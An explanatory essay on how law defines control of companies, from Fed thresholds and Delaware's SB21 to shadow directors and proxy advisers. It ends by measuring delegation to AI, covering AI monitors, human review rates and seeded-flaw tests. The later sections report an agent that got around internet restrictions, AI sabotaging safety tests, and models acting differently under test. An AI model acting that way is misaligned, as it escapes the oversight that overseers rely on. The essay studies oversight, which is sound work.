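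| Investor's share of any class of votes | Directors and managers | Business with the company | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | A quarter of the board, the chief executive or two senior managers | 10% of its annual revenues or expenses | Power to make or block major decisions, through directors or a contract |
| 10% or more | More than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company | 5%, or any dealings on terms better or worse than the market's | A proxy contest that could bring its seats to a quarter of the board |
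| 15% or more | The chair of the board or one senior manager | 2% | None added |
| 25% or more | None needed | None needed | None needed |

The lists are cumulative, so an investor with 16 percent has to check the first three rows. Some ties create a presumption of control regardless of the investor's share of the votes, such as a contract to direct the company's management or ownership of a third of its total equity, including non-voting shares.

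The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* (2023) explains which contract rights count toward control. For an investor with 5 percent of the votes, these include a right to restrict new lines of business, dividends, mergers or the hiring of senior managers. The investor can still have a right to see financial reports, to be consulted regularly, or to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage. Anyone the investor nominated to the board counts as its director, even if they have never worked for it, but a non-voting observer doesn't.

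Critics objected in the most detail to the figures for business dealings. The Fed reasons that a company which depends on a shareholder for much of its revenue will try to keep that shareholder happy. Its draft also counted dealings that mattered to the investor but not to the company. Critics replied that these give the investor a motive to interfere but not the means, and the Fed dropped them. It kept its percentages, although one critic wanted to raise the first from 10 percent to 50. Others proposed presuming control only when an investor threatens to withdraw its business. That test would miss an investor that is such an important supplier that it never needs to make a threat.

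### An investor with 12 percent

Suppose Example Co owns a bank and spends $4 billion a year. Another company holds 12 percent of Example Co's votes and one of its nine board seats, and runs its computer systems for $240 million a year.

The director alone would not trigger a presumption of control, since one seat in nine is well below a quarter of the board. But the contract makes up 6 percent of Example Co's expenses, and the presumption applies from 5 percent, so the Fed would presume that the investor controls Example Co. The investor could avoid this by cutting the contract below $200 million, or by selling shares until it held 9.9 percent, which would raise the limit on the contract to $400 million. If it instead raised its stake to 15 percent, the limit would fall to $80 million.

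The Fed would also presume control, even without the contract, if the director sat on a three-member committee with power to bind the company. One director would be a third of the members, and the rule allows at most a quarter. A seat on a four-member committee would be within that limit.

The investor can contest the presumption. After the Fed makes a preliminary finding of control, the investor has 30 days to offer to end the relationship, apply for approval to keep it, or dispute the finding, for instance by pointing to a larger rival shareholder. It gets a hearing if important facts are in dispute. But these proceedings are rare, according to the law firm Goodwin (2020), because investors treat the presumptions as "bright line" rules and arrange their deals to avoid them. The Fed also generally doesn't expect to find control where no presumption applies, so in practice the presumptions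 work much like fixed limits.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of dependence. A bank might let an AI system make most of its lending decisions even though the system accounts for less than 1 percent of the bank's expenses. The Federal Reserve partly covers such cases by keeping the power to act on business relationships that are necessary for a company's core functions and hard to replace.

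Fixed ownership thresholds can also cover harmless investors. Under a separate Fed rule on loans to bank insiders, several investment funds counted as insiders only because they held a stake in a bank. In July 2026 the Fed proposed to exempt funds that accept limits on their influence over lending (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed proposes to update rules on lending to bank insiders*, 2026).

### The same investor elsewhere

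The Investment Company Act of 1940, which governs mutual funds, defines control as the power to exercise a controlling influence over a company, unless that power comes only from holding an office in it. The Act presumes that a shareholder with more than 25 percent of the votes has control and that one with 25 percent or less does not. Evidence can overturn either presumption.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security, asks whether an investor can decide important matters such as closing a factory, entering a new business or appointing senior managers. A veto over such matters can amount to control. Standard protections for small investors, such as a right to block the sale of all the company's assets, don't count as control by themselves.

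Under European Union merger law, someone has control if "rights, contracts or any other means" give them the possibility of exercising decisive influence. In 2009 the European Commission fined the power company Electrabel €20 million for taking control of Compagnie Nationale du Rhône, a French electricity producer, without approval. Electrabel had just under 48 percent of the votes, but the Commission concluded from attendance at earlier shareholder meetings that this was enough for a stable majority. Electrabel had reached that position in 2003 but did not formally notify the Commission until 2008.

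Britain's register of people with significant control covers anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or who has the right to appoint most of its board. It also covers people who have "significant influence or control" by other means. Absolute power to change the business plan would normally qualify, but an ordinary supply contract would not.

| Test | Likely result for the investor with 12 percent |
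|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Presumed controller, because of the contract |
| Investment Company Act | Presumed not to be a controller |
| Foreign-investment committee | Depends on whether it can decide or veto important matters |
| EU merger law | Probably not a controller, unless the stake and the contract together give it decisive influence |
| UK register | Probably not a controller |

The Fed's test is the easiest to meet, even though it has the heaviest consequences. A company that controls a bank comes under permanent supervision, while an entry in the British register imposes little burden. The Fed's thresholds are low because the 1956 Act was meant to keep unfit owners away from banks and to separate banking from other commerce.

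Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, surveyed American statutes that use the concept of control for purposes similar to those of company law. He found that control under all of them depends on how power works in practice, and that none requires a third of the votes. Thirteen states' securities laws presume control at 10, 20 or 25 percent. A California rule for brokers treats 10 percent as conclusive, but no state's securities law rules out control below a given figure. Laster uses the survey to argue against a recent change in Delaware law, and he chose which statutes to count as comparable. The Investment Company Act also fits his findings less well, because it presumes that a holder with 25 percent or less has no control.

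### Delaware's open test

In Delaware, a controlling shareholder owes duties to the other shareholders. If it benefits from a deal that may harm them, a court may require proof that both the price and the negotiations were fair. The outcome of a lawsuit therefore often depends on whether a large shareholder had control.

In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the French company Alcatel was a controller of Lynch Communication Systems because it exercised control over Lynch's business affairs. Alcatel had 43.3 percent of the votes and five of the eleven directors. When the board considered renewing the top managers' contracts, one of Alcatel's directors told the others, "You have to do what we tell you", and the board gave way.

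Courts had used this kind of evidence long before. In the following cases, most of which Laster describes, the size of the stake did little to determine whether the court found control.

| Case | Stake | Other evidence | Did the court find control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loft v. Guth* (1938) | About 11% | President and chairman whom few directors dared to oppose | Yes |
| *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) | 43.3% | Five of eleven directors, and a board that gave way | Yes |
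| *Cysive* (2003) | 35% | Chairman and hands-on chief executive | Yes |
| *Morton's* (2013) | 27.7% | Two of ten directors | No |
| *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) | 21.9% | Chief executive with close ties to directors | Yes, over his own pay |

The last case concerned the pay package, worth up to $55.8 billion, that Tesla gave Elon Musk in 2018. McCormick, the judge who had struck down the Williams pill, found that Musk controlled the negotiations over the package, and she cancelled it. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, and Musk urged other companies to leave Delaware too.

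In December 2025 the Supreme Court restored the package. Lawyers disagree about whether the finding of control still stands. Laster lists the decision as affirming liability and reversing only the remedy, while *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) lists it simply as a reversal.

### Senate Bill 21

By then Delaware had changed the test. Senate Bill 21, which the governor signed in March 2025, recognises three kinds of controlling shareholder:

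- a holder of a majority of the votes;
- a holder with the right to elect a majority of the directors, or directors who have most of the board's votes;
- a holder of at least a third of the votes who also has the power to exercise managerial authority, if the two together give it power equivalent to a majority holder's.

Musk, on the facts of 2018, and Guth would both fail all three parts of this test, regardless of how much their directors feared them. Alcatel would meet the one-third threshold but could argue that it never managed Lynch. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the statute in early 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, rejecting a claim that it unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers.

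The statute's scope is still unsettled. Bishop and colleagues describe a narrow reading, in which the definition applies only to deals involving a conflict of interest, and a broad one, in which it replaces the old test.

Bishop and colleagues mostly welcome Delaware's clearer rule because it lets investors know before they act whether they would count as controllers. In late 2011 the hedge fund Pershing Square built a 14.2 percent stake in Canadian Pacific Railway and campaigned for a new chief executive. By the annual meeting the following May, the incumbent and five directors had stepped aside. If the railway had been a Delaware company, nobody could have been sure under the old test whether a court would later call Pershing Square a controller. Ten leading corporate lawyers interviewed by Bishop and colleagues said this uncertainty complicated deals and discouraged investors from pressing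 managers. Those lawyers advise the investors who gain from a clear rule, so their evidence is more useful for judging the old test's drawbacks than its benefits to small shareholders.

The same certainty lets shareholders arrange their holdings to stay below the threshold. Bishop and colleagues write that the statute turns control into "an ex-ante design choice", which an investor can make when it structures a deal. Suppose Example Co's chief executive holds 33 percent of the votes. At 75 percent turnout, the chief executive needs only 10.7 percent of the other votes cast to win a board election. Yet if Example Co buys a business from the chief executive at a generous price, a court applying the statute can't treat the chief executive as a controlling shareholder. The chief executive still owes duties as an officer, and the directors who approve the purchase owe duties of their own, but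 the other shareholders have one fewer ground for challenging it.

The US Supreme Court had already declined twice to rule that control always requires a third of the votes, in a 1937 case about an Illinois utility law and a 1939 case about a federal statute. Congress moved further from fixed thresholds with the "controlling influence" test of 1970. Investors also plan around the Fed's thresholds, Goodwin reports, so an open test doesn't prevent avoidance. But it does let the regulator respond when someone below the thresholds turns out to be running the company. Delaware's courts have lost much of that power, at least for the deals the statute covers.

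### Control without any shares

Most of these tests start from a stake in the company, but Berle and Means recognised by 1932 that someone could control a company without owning any of it. Sokol and Rhee argue in *Control Capture and Competition* that contracts giving this kind of control are a growing gap in American merger law, especially in technology.

Suppose Example Co makes computers and can get a vital chip from only one manufacturer. The manufacturer will supply it only if Example Co buys no chips from rivals, takes the manufacturer's software as well, and asks permission before it enters a new market. The manufacturer now has more say over Example Co's products than a shareholder with 30 percent might have. But it owns no shares, so it doesn't have to file a Schedule 13D or make a mandatory bid, and it can't trigger a poison pill.

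A supply contract that gives one firm practical control of another would probably escape advance merger review too. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the American competition authorities before large purchases of shares or assets, but not before signing a supply contract. The authorities can still sue if the contract harms competition, but by then rivals may have left the market, and courts are reluctant to restructure companies afterwards. Sokol and Rhee want companies to notify the authorities in advance of contracts that give this kind of control.

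Sokol and Rhee find support in the government's merger guidelines. Companies often defend a merger by pointing to savings it would bring, but the guidelines disregard savings that the companies could get through a contract instead. Sokol and Rhee argue that if the authorities treat a contract as a substitute for a merger when counting benefits, they should do the same when counting harms.

This shows that the gap exists, but not how often companies use it. Sokol and Rhee were inspired by investigations into Microsoft and Nvidia, and they make their argument conditional on the allegations being true. Their proposal also needs a way to tell a controlling contract from an ordinary one, since almost every loan or supply agreement restricts somebody's choices.

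Existing rules partly address control through contracts. The Federal Reserve ignores most vetoes in a lender's contract unless the lender also has at least 5 percent of the votes, but it presumes control when a contract lets someone direct a company's general management, whatever their stake. The European Commission can count a long-term supply contract towards decisive influence if the companies also have structural links, such as a shareholding.

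Neither approach would clearly cover the chip manufacturer, which has no stake in Example Co and doesn't manage it. The manufacturer's power depends on how long Example Co would need to find another supplier and how much business it would lose in the meantime. If a rival starts selling an equally good chip, Example Co can let the contract expire, or break it and pay damages. By contrast, a 30 percent shareholder keeps its votes until it chooses to sell them.

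## Control through advice that boards and shareholders follow

A person can also direct a company without owning shares or having a contract, if its directors do whatever that person advises. British law calls such a person a shadow director. Judges have spent three decades working out when advice becomes control. An AI system that only makes recommendations raises the same question.

### Shadow directors and de facto directors

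Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, defines a shadow director as a person on whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act". A person is not a shadow director merely because the board follows advice they give in a professional capacity, so a solicitor whose advice the board always takes is normally not one. The Act makes similar exceptions for government ministers giving guidance and for people exercising powers under a statute. A parent company also does not take on a director's general duties to its subsidiaries merely because it directs them.

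A shadow director of a company that becomes insolvent can be liable for wrongful trading, which broadly means continuing to trade when there was no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency. A court can also disqualify a shadow director from running companies. Even if the company stays solvent, a shadow director can owe it some of a director's ordinary duties, such as loyalty. Trower (2019) explains in *Standish & Ors v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc & Anor* that these duties cover only the matters on which the person gives instructions.

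A de facto director does a director's job without a valid appointment and owes the same duties as an appointed one. A shadow director tells the appointed directors what to do. Courts once treated the two roles as clearly distinct, but one person can now hold both at once, according to Morgan (2018) in *Instant Access Properties Ltd v Rosser & others*.

A person can take all of a company's important decisions without being its de facto director. Mr Holland ran a company that was the sole director of 42 others. In 2010 the Supreme Court held by three to two that he was not a de facto director of the 42. Hope (2010), in *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs and another*, reasoned that Holland had acted throughout as a director of the company he ran.

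### When advice counts as instruction

In *Hydrodam* (1994), the judge, Millett, said that a claimant must identify the company's directors and prove that the alleged shadow director told them how to act, that they did so, and that they were accustomed to doing so. He also looked for a pattern of behaviour in which the board used no judgement of its own.

The Court of Appeal relaxed that last requirement in *Deverell*, decided in 2000 and reported in 2001. The trial judge had looked for a board that had surrendered its discretion, but the Court of Appeal held that the statute does not require this. It also held that non-professional advice can count as an instruction, because advice, directions and instructions are all forms of guidance. In most cases, a claimant only has to prove what the person communicated and what the board did as a result. The claimant does not have to show that either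 side thought of the communication as an order. The person's influence need not extend to everything the company does.

According to the case summary *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, it also doesn't matter whether the directors followed the advice mechanically or after thinking about it. If that is right, a board that considers each recommendation carefully and accepts nearly all of them could still have a shadow director.

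*Ultraframe* (2005) limited the idea of a shadow director in two ways. The judge, Lewison, accepted that a lender can watch its money closely and attach conditions to its support without running the company, even if the directors feel they have to agree. The same goes for a powerful customer or supplier. He also held that a person becomes a shadow director only once the board is accustomed to following them. Maitland Chambers' *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors (2005)* explains that becoming one does not invalidate that person's earlier transactions with the company.

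In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), another judge required habitual obedience from all the directors, "or at least a consistent majority of them", so a single obedient director is not enough. The judges in these cases did not specify how many decisions or months make a habit. At Example Co, an adviser would need at least five of the nine directors to follow the advice consistently, but a court would have to decide whether six months of this was enough.

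### Smithton v. Naggar

Guy Naggar was chairman of a financial group that held 50.1 percent of the votes in Hobart, a broker. Companies connected to him were among Hobart's largest clients. When the group collapsed in July 2008, Hobart lost about £4.7 million on trades with two of those companies. Hobart sued Naggar personally, claiming he had been its de facto or shadow director. One executive testified that staff understood that "if Guy asks you to do something – you do it".

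In *Smithton Ltd v Naggar*, Rose (2013) gave little weight to such impressions, which Naggar could hardly disprove, and examined the individual incidents instead.

| What happened | How Hobart saw it | The judge's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naggar received daily reports on every client's position | Only a director would see them | He was watching the majority shareholder's risk |
| Staff sought his approval for spending on office refurbishment | He made the board's decisions | The shareholders' agreement required the majority shareholder's consent |
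| He told brokers which shares to buy | They followed his orders | He was acting for a client |
| A manager asked whether he was happy with a piece of office art | He controlled daily business | He and Hobart's chairman were rival art collectors |

The trial papers included about 200 of the daily reports. Naggar had commented by email on 16 of them, and 12 of those comments came before Hobart became a separate company. The judge accepted that he had probably also commented by phone and in person, but thought his interest was what one would expect from someone in his position.

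She also looked for signs that other people were making up their own minds. A director appointed by Naggar's group recalled that Naggar's favourite phrase was "In your hands". Another sometimes consulted Naggar but went to other people in the group when they knew more about the subject. When Naggar asked Hobart to report a particular trade to the market, an executive first checked with the compliance officer. She found no evidence that most of the board were accustomed to following Naggar's instructions.

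The Court of Appeal upheld her findings in July 2014, according to the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2014). In its judgment, which Morgan quotes, the court added that being consulted about a board's decisions, or asked to approve them, does not generally make someone a director, because they do not make the decision. Whether someone is a de facto or shadow director is a "question of fact and degree".

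The test can be met. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* describes a case in which two men had controlled how three companies used their trading income and paid their suppliers. The court held that they had been directors or shadow directors and were unfit to manage companies. But the legal scholar Witney argues that becoming a shadow director is quite hard, since the company's directors must act on what an outsider tells them, not merely ask for advice.

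Even a proven shadow director may escape liability. West Register, a subsidiary of Royal Bank of Scotland, appointed an observer to attend the board meetings of Bowlplex, a bowling company that had breached the terms of its loans from the bank. Shareholders said he added items to the board's agendas, insisted on a new chairman and told that chairman to dismiss the managing director. The bank accepted, for the sake of argument, that this made him a shadow director. The shareholders still lost, because they had not linked any of his instructions to the restructuring they were suing over, which left West Register with 60 percent of the company. They had also pleaded that the company had no choice but to accept the bank's terms. The judge, Trower, held that this contradicted their claim, because a board that gives in to commercial pressure is not following a direction.

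That distinction helps the most powerful outsiders, because the more a company needs its lender, the more easily the lender can say the board obeyed out of necessity.

### A board that always agrees

A board that checks advice and follows it when it is good leaves much the same record as a board that has stopped checking. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations to Example Co, of which five are wrong. A careful board catches four of the five and accepts the other 96, while a board that has stopped checking accepts all 100.

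Suppose a court has evidence of only ten decisions. If a careful board has a 4 percent chance of rejecting each recommendation, independently of the others, it would accept all ten about 66 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰), but it would accept 100 in a row less than 2 percent of the time. A long record of unbroken agreement would therefore be strong evidence that a board was not careful, but only because the adviser makes fairly frequent mistakes. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong and a careful board still caught four fifths of the errors, it would accept all 100 recommendations about 92 percent of the time.

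Judges in these cases therefore rely on other facts, such as the role in which the adviser spoke, who else the directors consulted, and what the directors did when they had reason to object. This approach works best when the adviser has another role that explains the advice, as Naggar did, and less well when the adviser's only job is to recommend. A more direct test is whether the board notices an error, but a court reviewing old minutes can use it only if there was an error to notice.

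### Proxy advisers

Large fund managers may each have to vote as shareholders on tens of thousands of proposals a year, so many of them buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the American market.

It is hard to tell how many votes a recommendation changes, because ISS tends to oppose proposals that shareholders would have disliked anyway. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen addressed this problem in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), a study of shareholders' advisory votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011. ISS looked more closely at companies whose share returns fell below a cut-off based on their industry's median, which made a negative recommendation more likely. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so a sudden drop in support just below it was probably due to ISS.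 Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support by about 25 percentage points.

At 75 percent turnout, that would be almost 19 million votes at Example Co, equivalent to a 19 percent shareholder changing sides. Means set the threshold for minority control at about 20 percent, but an adviser can reach that level without owning a share. The comparison is limited because the estimate applies only to companies near the cut-off, in votes that did not bind the board. Investors may think harder about a contested election, and the largest asset managers employ their own voting analysts.

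Some investors follow an adviser almost automatically, a practice that critics call robovoting. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that more than a quarter of the mutual funds they studied relied almost entirely on ISS. In *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* (2021), the law professor Paul Rose counted 114 institutional investors that voted in lockstep with either ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020.

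The advisers reply that their clients choose the policy. Besides its standard guidelines, ISS offers versions for investors with particular priorities, such as religious or trade union funds, and applies policies that clients write themselves. A fund that always votes as ISS recommends may therefore have set the policy behind those recommendations. This is a good answer for a fund that wrote its own policy, but a weaker one for a fund that accepted the standard guidelines and never looked at how ISS applied them. The two funds' voting records could be identical. In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop offering a single house view from 2027 and move its clients to policies of their own.

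American governments have tried several ways of restraining the advisers:

- In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the SEC's attempt to regulate their recommendations as proxy solicitation. An adviser that gives a client the advice it paid for, the court held, is not asking for the client's vote.
- Texas passed a law in 2025 that would make advisers disclose when a recommendation rests on non-financial grounds. A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis shortly before it was due to take effect that September.
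- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC, the competition authorities and the Labor Department to review the advisers' conduct and the rules that apply to them. Among other things, the SEC was to consider whether investment managers who coordinate their votes through an adviser form a group under the ownership-reporting rules.

Some investors are replacing the advisers with software. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing an internal memo, reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using outside advisers for votes at American companies. An in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and advise portfolio managers.

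JPMorgan's own tool removes a shared adviser, and JPMorgan can change the tool, which it could not do with ISS. But a portfolio manager can accept a machine's recommendations as automatically as an adviser's. If many investors built such tools on the same few AI models, their votes might become as closely aligned as when they all subscribed to ISS.

### Could an AI system be a shadow director?

In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. Legal writing on AI in the boardroom often cites this example, and Florian Möslein discusses it in *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018). VITAL could not legally be a director, so its seat was a matter of publicity and internal practice. A shadow director doesn't need an appointment, so that category looks like a better fit for software.

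Suppose Example Co were British, and for three years its board had adopted every strategy that an AI system recommended. Under *Deverell*, the board's habit might be enough to make the system a shadow director, even though it only gave advice. But section 251 applies to "a person", which in British statutes normally includes companies and other bodies of people, and a computer program is neither. The system can't owe duties, pay compensation or be disqualified, so calling it a shadow director would achieve nothing unless the law first made it a legal person.

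The AI system's supplier is usually a company, so it could qualify as a shadow director. *Deverell* supports this because it doesn't require the person giving the advice to have meant it as an instruction. A supplier that adjusted the system to steer Example Co towards its own products would be a plausible candidate. An ordinary supplier would have several defences. It may not know what the system told the board, so a court would have to treat the output as the supplier's own communication. It might also claim the exception for professional advice, which Parliament wrote with human advisers in mind. And under *Ultraframe*, even strong influence over a customer does not by itself make a supplier responsible for running the business.

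An executive who chooses the system's questions and presents its answers to the board may be easier to hold responsible. If the executive isn't a director but most of the board habitually adopts those answers, a court could treat the executive as the source of the instructions and the system as a tool.

If no person is behind the advice, responsibility stays with the directors who followed it. The Companies Act requires them to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care and skill. It also requires every company to have at least one human director so that, as the Supreme Court explained in the *Holland* case, somebody can be held to account. These rules identify who should answer for a decision after something has gone wrong, but they do not require a board to tell its shareholders that it has begun to rely on AI.

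## Measuring how much an institution has delegated to AI

Rules on share ownership can use a percentage because votes are easy to count. An institution that wanted to report its reliance on AI would first have to decide what to count. An institution delegates to AI when it lets an AI system make a decision or routinely adopts what the system recommends. AI influence is the extent to which AI output determines an institution's decisions, and it can look enormous or negligible depending on what the institution counts.

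### Ten thousand purchases

Suppose Example Co makes 10,000 purchases a year, totaling $4 billion. An AI system makes 9,500 small ones, totaling $200 million, without human approval. Managers sign the other 500, worth $7.6 million each, and follow the system's recommendation in 480 of them.

| What Example Co counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Purchases the system makes itself | 95% |
| Money the system spends itself | 5% |
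| Purchases it makes itself or that follow its advice | 99.8% |
| Money it spends itself or that follows its advice | 96.2% |

The last figure is 5 + 95 × 480/500. All four figures are accurate, so a company that wanted to look cautious could truthfully report 5 percent.

A count also depends on how the company records decisions. If Example Co logs the small purchases in 95 batches of 100, the system makes 95 of 595 recorded decisions, and its share falls from 95 to 16 percent. Weighting by money avoids this, but the result then depends on the size of the purchases where managers rejected the system's advice. If those 20 purchases made up half of the money the managers signed for, the last figure in the table would be 52.5 percent.

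Counting adopted advice can also overstate AI influence, because managers may have made the same choice without it. If they would have made 400 of the 480 choices anyway, the system's advice changed only 80, worth $608 million. Adding the money the system spends on its own brings the share to 20.2 percent. Example Co could estimate how many choices the advice changed by having managers record their own choice on some purchases before they see the recommendation.

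Money is a poor unit for decisions whose importance has little to do with their price. Switching off a safety alarm costs nothing.

### What the AI companies publish

The most detailed figures on delegation come from companies that build AI, which use their own systems heavily. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". It measures this on a scale of automation levels, from AL0 to AL5, developed by the research group Epoch AI.

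| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 and AL2 | Less than at AL3 | More than at AL3 |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely, make the judgement calls and join the parts together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | The whole task, from finding the problem to putting a solution into use | Nothing |

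Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

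People still supervise and approve the work at AL4, so the 26 percent is not a share of final decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the figure in its summary as a sign that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment, but the body of the report says that people still control such decisions. The 26 percent is also not an upper limit on AI influence, because the people who approve the work may accept whatever they see.

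OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports how long its AI agents run. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The ratio had been below one before June. Pistillo and colleagues report that it was 5.7 by November.

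An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. A researcher who runs four agents at once for eight hours uses four agent-workdays, even if all four fail. One project can also make up most of the total. Pistillo and colleagues describe OpenAI running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous problem in mathematics. If all of them ran the whole time, they used about 110,000 agent-workdays in less than four days.

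OpenAI also sorts its agents' output by type of work and finds that high-level planning makes up only a tiny part. This is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because the share is measured by how much text the agents produce. An agent can propose an expensive experiment in one sentence and then need thousands of lines to fix a bug. Better evidence is that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says its staff still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

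The share of code that AI writes is another common measure, but it is nearing its upper limit. It was 80 percent at Anthropic in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90 percent by November. It can rise by less than ten more points, however much more control the company hands over.

### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues propose measures for the delegation that remains, which they divide into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as what to research and which systems to deploy. They worry that a company could unknowingly delegate all three to an AI system with aims of its own, which could then sabotage safety tests or pass its aims on to the systems it helps to build.

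Delegating work to AI creates pressure to delegate the review too. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine to write the code and one to check it. Halving the time for checks saves 5 percent of the total. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the project takes two days, and halving the checks saves 25 percent. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

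People at Anthropic already see very little of what the agents do. Every action on the company's most-used internal platform passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. A separate monitor reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

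The monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, and people review one in 2,000 of those flagged, so a person reads one transcript in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the flagging rate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. They also infer from OpenAI's figures that its monitors pass on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions for human review.

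A low rate of human review is not necessarily dangerous. A bank doesn't need an employee to check every card payment if its software catches most of the fraud. The rate also doesn't measure how well people review, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report results as well as quantities.

| What AI might take over | Proposed measure | What the company would report |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Detection of flaws | Share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and people |
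| Review | Time to review and fix | Delay from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix |
| Choice of research | Automation level | AL0 to AL5 for each type of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Choice of research | Resources | Computing power that AI may allocate without approval, and its access to training runs and tests |
| Authorisation | Reserved decisions | List of decisions that only people may authorise |
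| Authorisation | Human judgement | Share of planted flawed proposals that people override |
| Authorisation | Breaches | Every case in which an AI system made a reserved decision |

### Planting errors

A seeded-flaw test plants known errors among AI outputs and measures how many the reviewers catch. It can distinguish a careful board from one that has stopped checking, which courts in shadow-director cases often cannot do from old minutes. If the test includes five flawed recommendations, a board that has stopped checking will miss all five every time, while a board that catches 80% of errors will miss all five only about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵).

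American regulators already require such tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results, and can face sanctions for wrong answers.

Apollo has run similar tests on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said it didn't evaluate its human review steps extensively, and OpenAI lists standards for its reviewers as future work.

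The proposed score combines the results of monitors and people, which can conceal how much a company has delegated. Suppose the monitors at one company catch 90 of 100 planted flaws and its staff catch none of the other ten. At a second company, the monitors catch 60 and the staff catch 30 of the remaining 40. Both companies miss 10 percent, but the staff at the first contribute nothing. Pistillo and colleagues say the measure should focus on human reviewers, which would require each company to publish separate scores for its staff and its monitors.

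The testers also have to choose where to plant the flaws. Planting them at random across all transcripts tests the whole system. But if people read only one transcript in a million, they will almost never see a randomly planted flaw unless a monitor picks it out, so testing the reviewers' skill requires planting flaws in the transcripts they read.

A small test can make reviewers seem more reliable than they are. Reviewers who miss 14 percent of flaws would still catch all 20 flaws in a test about one time in 20. Pistillo and colleagues add that scores probably overstate performance in real work, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers can also only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, and a capable AI system might make other kinds.

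The same method can test the people who authorise major decisions. In a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant had an AI agent secretly assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. The report doesn't say how often they would have chosen it unaided, so it is unclear how much the agents changed participants' choices. Planted proposals that are clearly wrong avoid this problem, because approving one is a mistake whatever the reason.

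### Delays, closed loops and reserved decisions

An agent can keep working until somebody stops it, so the time taken to review and fix a problem measures how long people lack control. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Stopping the run took up most of the total of almost three hours, so it helps to report each delay separately.

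The delay could grow quickly in a crisis. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, though perhaps not fast enough. A company could also shorten the delay by letting AI resolve the flags itself, so under the proposal it would report separate figures for those cases.

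The main problem with automation levels is that an average can hide complete delegation in one place. Suppose a company has 100 research projects with four equal tasks each, and AI leads 26 percent of the tasks. It might lead one or two tasks in every project, so that people lead at least half of each. Or it might lead all four tasks in 26 projects and none in the rest. Reporting every project in which AI leads all the tasks would distinguish these cases.

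What an AI system can do with its autonomy depends on its resources. An agent that only makes code run faster can do little to change a company's direction, even if nobody supervises it closely. An agent that can start large experiments without approval could influence how the next AI model turns out. Pistillo and colleagues consider computing power especially important because experiments require it. In this respect it resembles the money in Example Co's purchases, and it has the same weakness as a unit of measurement, since turning off a monitor takes almost no computing power.

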